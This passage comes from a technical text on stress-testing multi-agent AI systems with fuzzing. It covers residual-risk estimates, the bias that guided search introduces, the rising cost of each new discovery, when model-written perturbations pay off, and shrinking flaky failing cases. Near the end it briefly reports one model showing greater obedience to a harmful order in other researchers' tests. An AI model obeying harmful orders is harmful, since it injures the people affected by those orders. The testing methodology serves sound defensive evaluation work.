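The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to deployed machine-learning systems, calls defining these categories a key step. If the tester decides that the six single failures in the market belong to two kinds, three to each, the estimate falls from 3% to zero.

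The usual estimate also assumes that each run shows only one kind. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability of finding something new becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which are three of the 100, giving 3%. On eight benchmark programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. The method suits agents well, because one collapsing market can produce many new kinds of failure at once.

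The estimate also covers only what the fuzzer can generate. If a fuzzer never adds agents to the market, it can't estimate the risk from new ones.

Guided search causes a more serious problem, because the estimate assumes that every run comes from the same process. A guided fuzzer changes that process whenever it saves a seed, which makes failures close to that seed more likely. Ten minutes into one campaign, Böhme's forecast for coverage at 15 minutes was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators meant for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk when the search is guided. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches the target risk may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

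One way around this is to search and estimate separately. The tester uses the guided fuzzer to look for failures, then draws a new batch of perturbations by a fixed random rule and uses only that batch for the estimate. The 200 market runs would have to come from such a batch.

Checking the estimate after every run also creates a bias, because a tester who stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough may have stopped when it was low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure, and the bound stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It also held in experiments where one session could contain several kinds of failure.

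### Each discovery costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what a tester gains from more machines. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 programs, then shortened the recorded times to simulate the faster fuzzing that more machines would allow. With twice the machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, it needed exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug. They assumed that the machines could share their finds without overhead, so real campaigns would do worse.

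The table of failure rates suggests why. If a system has three failures that occur in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs, each rarer one takes about ten times as many runs to find as the one before.

Böhme and Falk studied ordinary programs, and nobody has shown that failures among agents follow the same pattern. If they do, the market's 3% chance of a new kind of failure after 200 runs implies a chance of about 6/n after n runs. Each doubling of the number of runs would then reveal about 6 × ln 2, or roughly four, new kinds. The next 200 runs would find about four, and finding another four would take 400 more. A tester may then gain more by changing the kind of perturbation than by continuing the campaign.

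### When a costlier generator pays

Better tests are worth extra time only up to a point. In a talk, Böhme (2023) returned to the toy program that crashes on the word "bad!". Random guessing needs roughly four billion tries, which his computer made in 6.3 seconds. A white-box fuzzer needs only about three inputs, but it is slower overall if each takes more than 2.1 seconds.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out a general limit. They compared random testing with an ideal systematic method that never tests the same region of inputs twice. If the goal is to know that a program works on a share x of its inputs, a systematic test can cost at most

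1 / (2.718 × x × (1 − x))

times as much as a random one. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. Their model assumes that an input either always fails or never does, which rules out most agents.

A simpler rule works for both. Let g be the cost of generating a test, e the cost of running it and checking the result, and the hit rate the share of tests that expose a failure. A fixed budget pays for a number of tests proportional to 1/(g + e). The model therefore finds more failures only if it raises the hit rate by more than the factor

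(g_model + e) / (g_classical + e)

In Ni and Li's timings, Fuzz4All took 1.21 seconds to write a program, while LegoFuzz, which uses ordinary code for this step, took 0.019 seconds. If compiling and checking a program takes a tenth of a second, Fuzz4All's programs have to be 11 times as likely to expose a bug for it to find bugs as fast as LegoFuzz. If compiling and checking takes three seconds, they have to be only 1.4 times as likely. The small Llama in the Csmith replication was much slower to write programs, and its programs were no more likely to expose a bug, so it was bound to find fewer bugs in the same time.

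Running agents costs far more than writing a test for them. With 50 agents taking 20 turns each, one run takes 1,000 model calls. Using one more call to write the perturbation adds 0.1% to the cost, which breaks even if the hit rate rises from 2% to 2.002%. Even if that call includes long logs and costs as much as 50 ordinary ones, it adds only 5%. In a multi-agent application that makes ten calls per run, one extra call adds 10%.

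The rule counts all hits equally. A model that keeps writing the same successful perturbation has a high hit rate but finds nothing new, so the tester should count only valid tests that expose a new kind of failure.

Using the model also takes far fewer calls than proving that it helps. If the model's perturbations cause failures in 4% of runs and random ones in 2%, a tester needs about 1,140 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 calls per run, that is nearly 2.3 million calls.

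### Shrinking a failing case

A failing run may contain eight perturbations, only one of which causes the failure. In ordinary software, testers remove the rest with delta debugging. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) credits the first version, called ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt. ddmin cuts the failing input in half and tests each half. If one half still fails, it discards the other and continues. If neither fails, it tries removing smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

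According to *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses ddmin to shorten instructions for agents, ddmin relies on a monotone test, meaning that if a set of pieces causes the failure, adding more pieces must not prevent it. Agents that behave randomly often break this rule, because a case that failed once may succeed when rerun.

Each check therefore needs several runs. Suppose that B defaults in 40% of runs with all eight perturbations and in 5% with none. The tester removes four of the perturbations and checks whether the failure remains. Seeing at least one default in 12 runs is weak evidence, because that happens 46% of the time even without perturbations. Requiring at least three defaults in 12 runs works better. The reduced case then passes 92% of the time if the default rate is still 40%, but only 2% of the time if the rate has fallen to 5%.

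Passing a check by chance is worse than failing one by chance, because it removes a perturbation that mattered, while failing by chance only leaves an unnecessary one in the case. If the reduction takes 15 checks, the tester needs 180 runs, or 180,000 model calls with 50 agents. For a failure that occurs in only 2% of runs, the tester would need about 2,200 runs just to see it once in each check.

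*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a version of delta debugging for systems with random behaviour, tested on a mobile robot and an industrial lift controller. The method checks reductions statistically, accepts some provisionally before the result is certain, and returns to an earlier test case if the failure has disappeared. The reduced cases often failed more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained fewer incidental sources of randomness. If that also happens with agents, the next check needs fewer runs after each successful reduction. The tester should still measure the final failure rate on fresh runs, since a case that survived many checks may have done so partly by chance.

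Removing agents before perturbations saves even more calls. If the failure persists with ten agents instead of 50, each later run takes 200 calls instead of 1,000. But a failure that depends on population size will disappear, and the tester then has to put the agents back.

### Making each check cheaper

Stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy if the tester sets the rule in advance. If the rule is three defaults in 12 runs, the tester can stop at the third default, or after ten runs with no defaults, because the two remaining runs can't produce three. If the failure still occurs in 40% of runs, the check takes about seven runs on average instead of 12. The tester can also end a single run as soon as its outcome is certain, for example when B has defaulted and the tester doesn't need to know anything else.

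With recorded replies, a tester doesn't have to generate the beginning of a run again. If the tester changes something at turn 15 of 20, only the last six turns need new replies, which reduces the number of calls from 1,000 to 300. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging tool for multi-agent systems that edits a step in a failed run and reruns the system to see whether the change helps.

The failure rate then applies only to that opening. If B defaults in half of the runs that continue from turn 15, but only one run in ten reaches a similar position, then about 5% of all runs end in default by this route. Because agents tend to diverge early, restarting late removes much of the variation that a tester may want to study.

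The tester can also replace the agents' model with a cheaper one. If the stand-in costs a twentieth as much, trying 1,000 perturbations once each costs the same as 50 runs with the real model. The tester can then repeat the most damaging perturbations with the real model. Repeating only those would miss failures that only the stronger model has, such as GPT-5's greater obedience to a harmful order in Jia and colleagues' tests, so some of the budget should go to repeating perturbations that the stand-in handled well.

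A compromise is to keep the real model for the few agents under study and use the stand-in for the rest. With five agents on the real model and 45 on the stand-in, a run costs about 15% as much as one with all 50 on the real model. The tester still has to confirm any failure by rerunning the test from the first turn with every agent on the real model.
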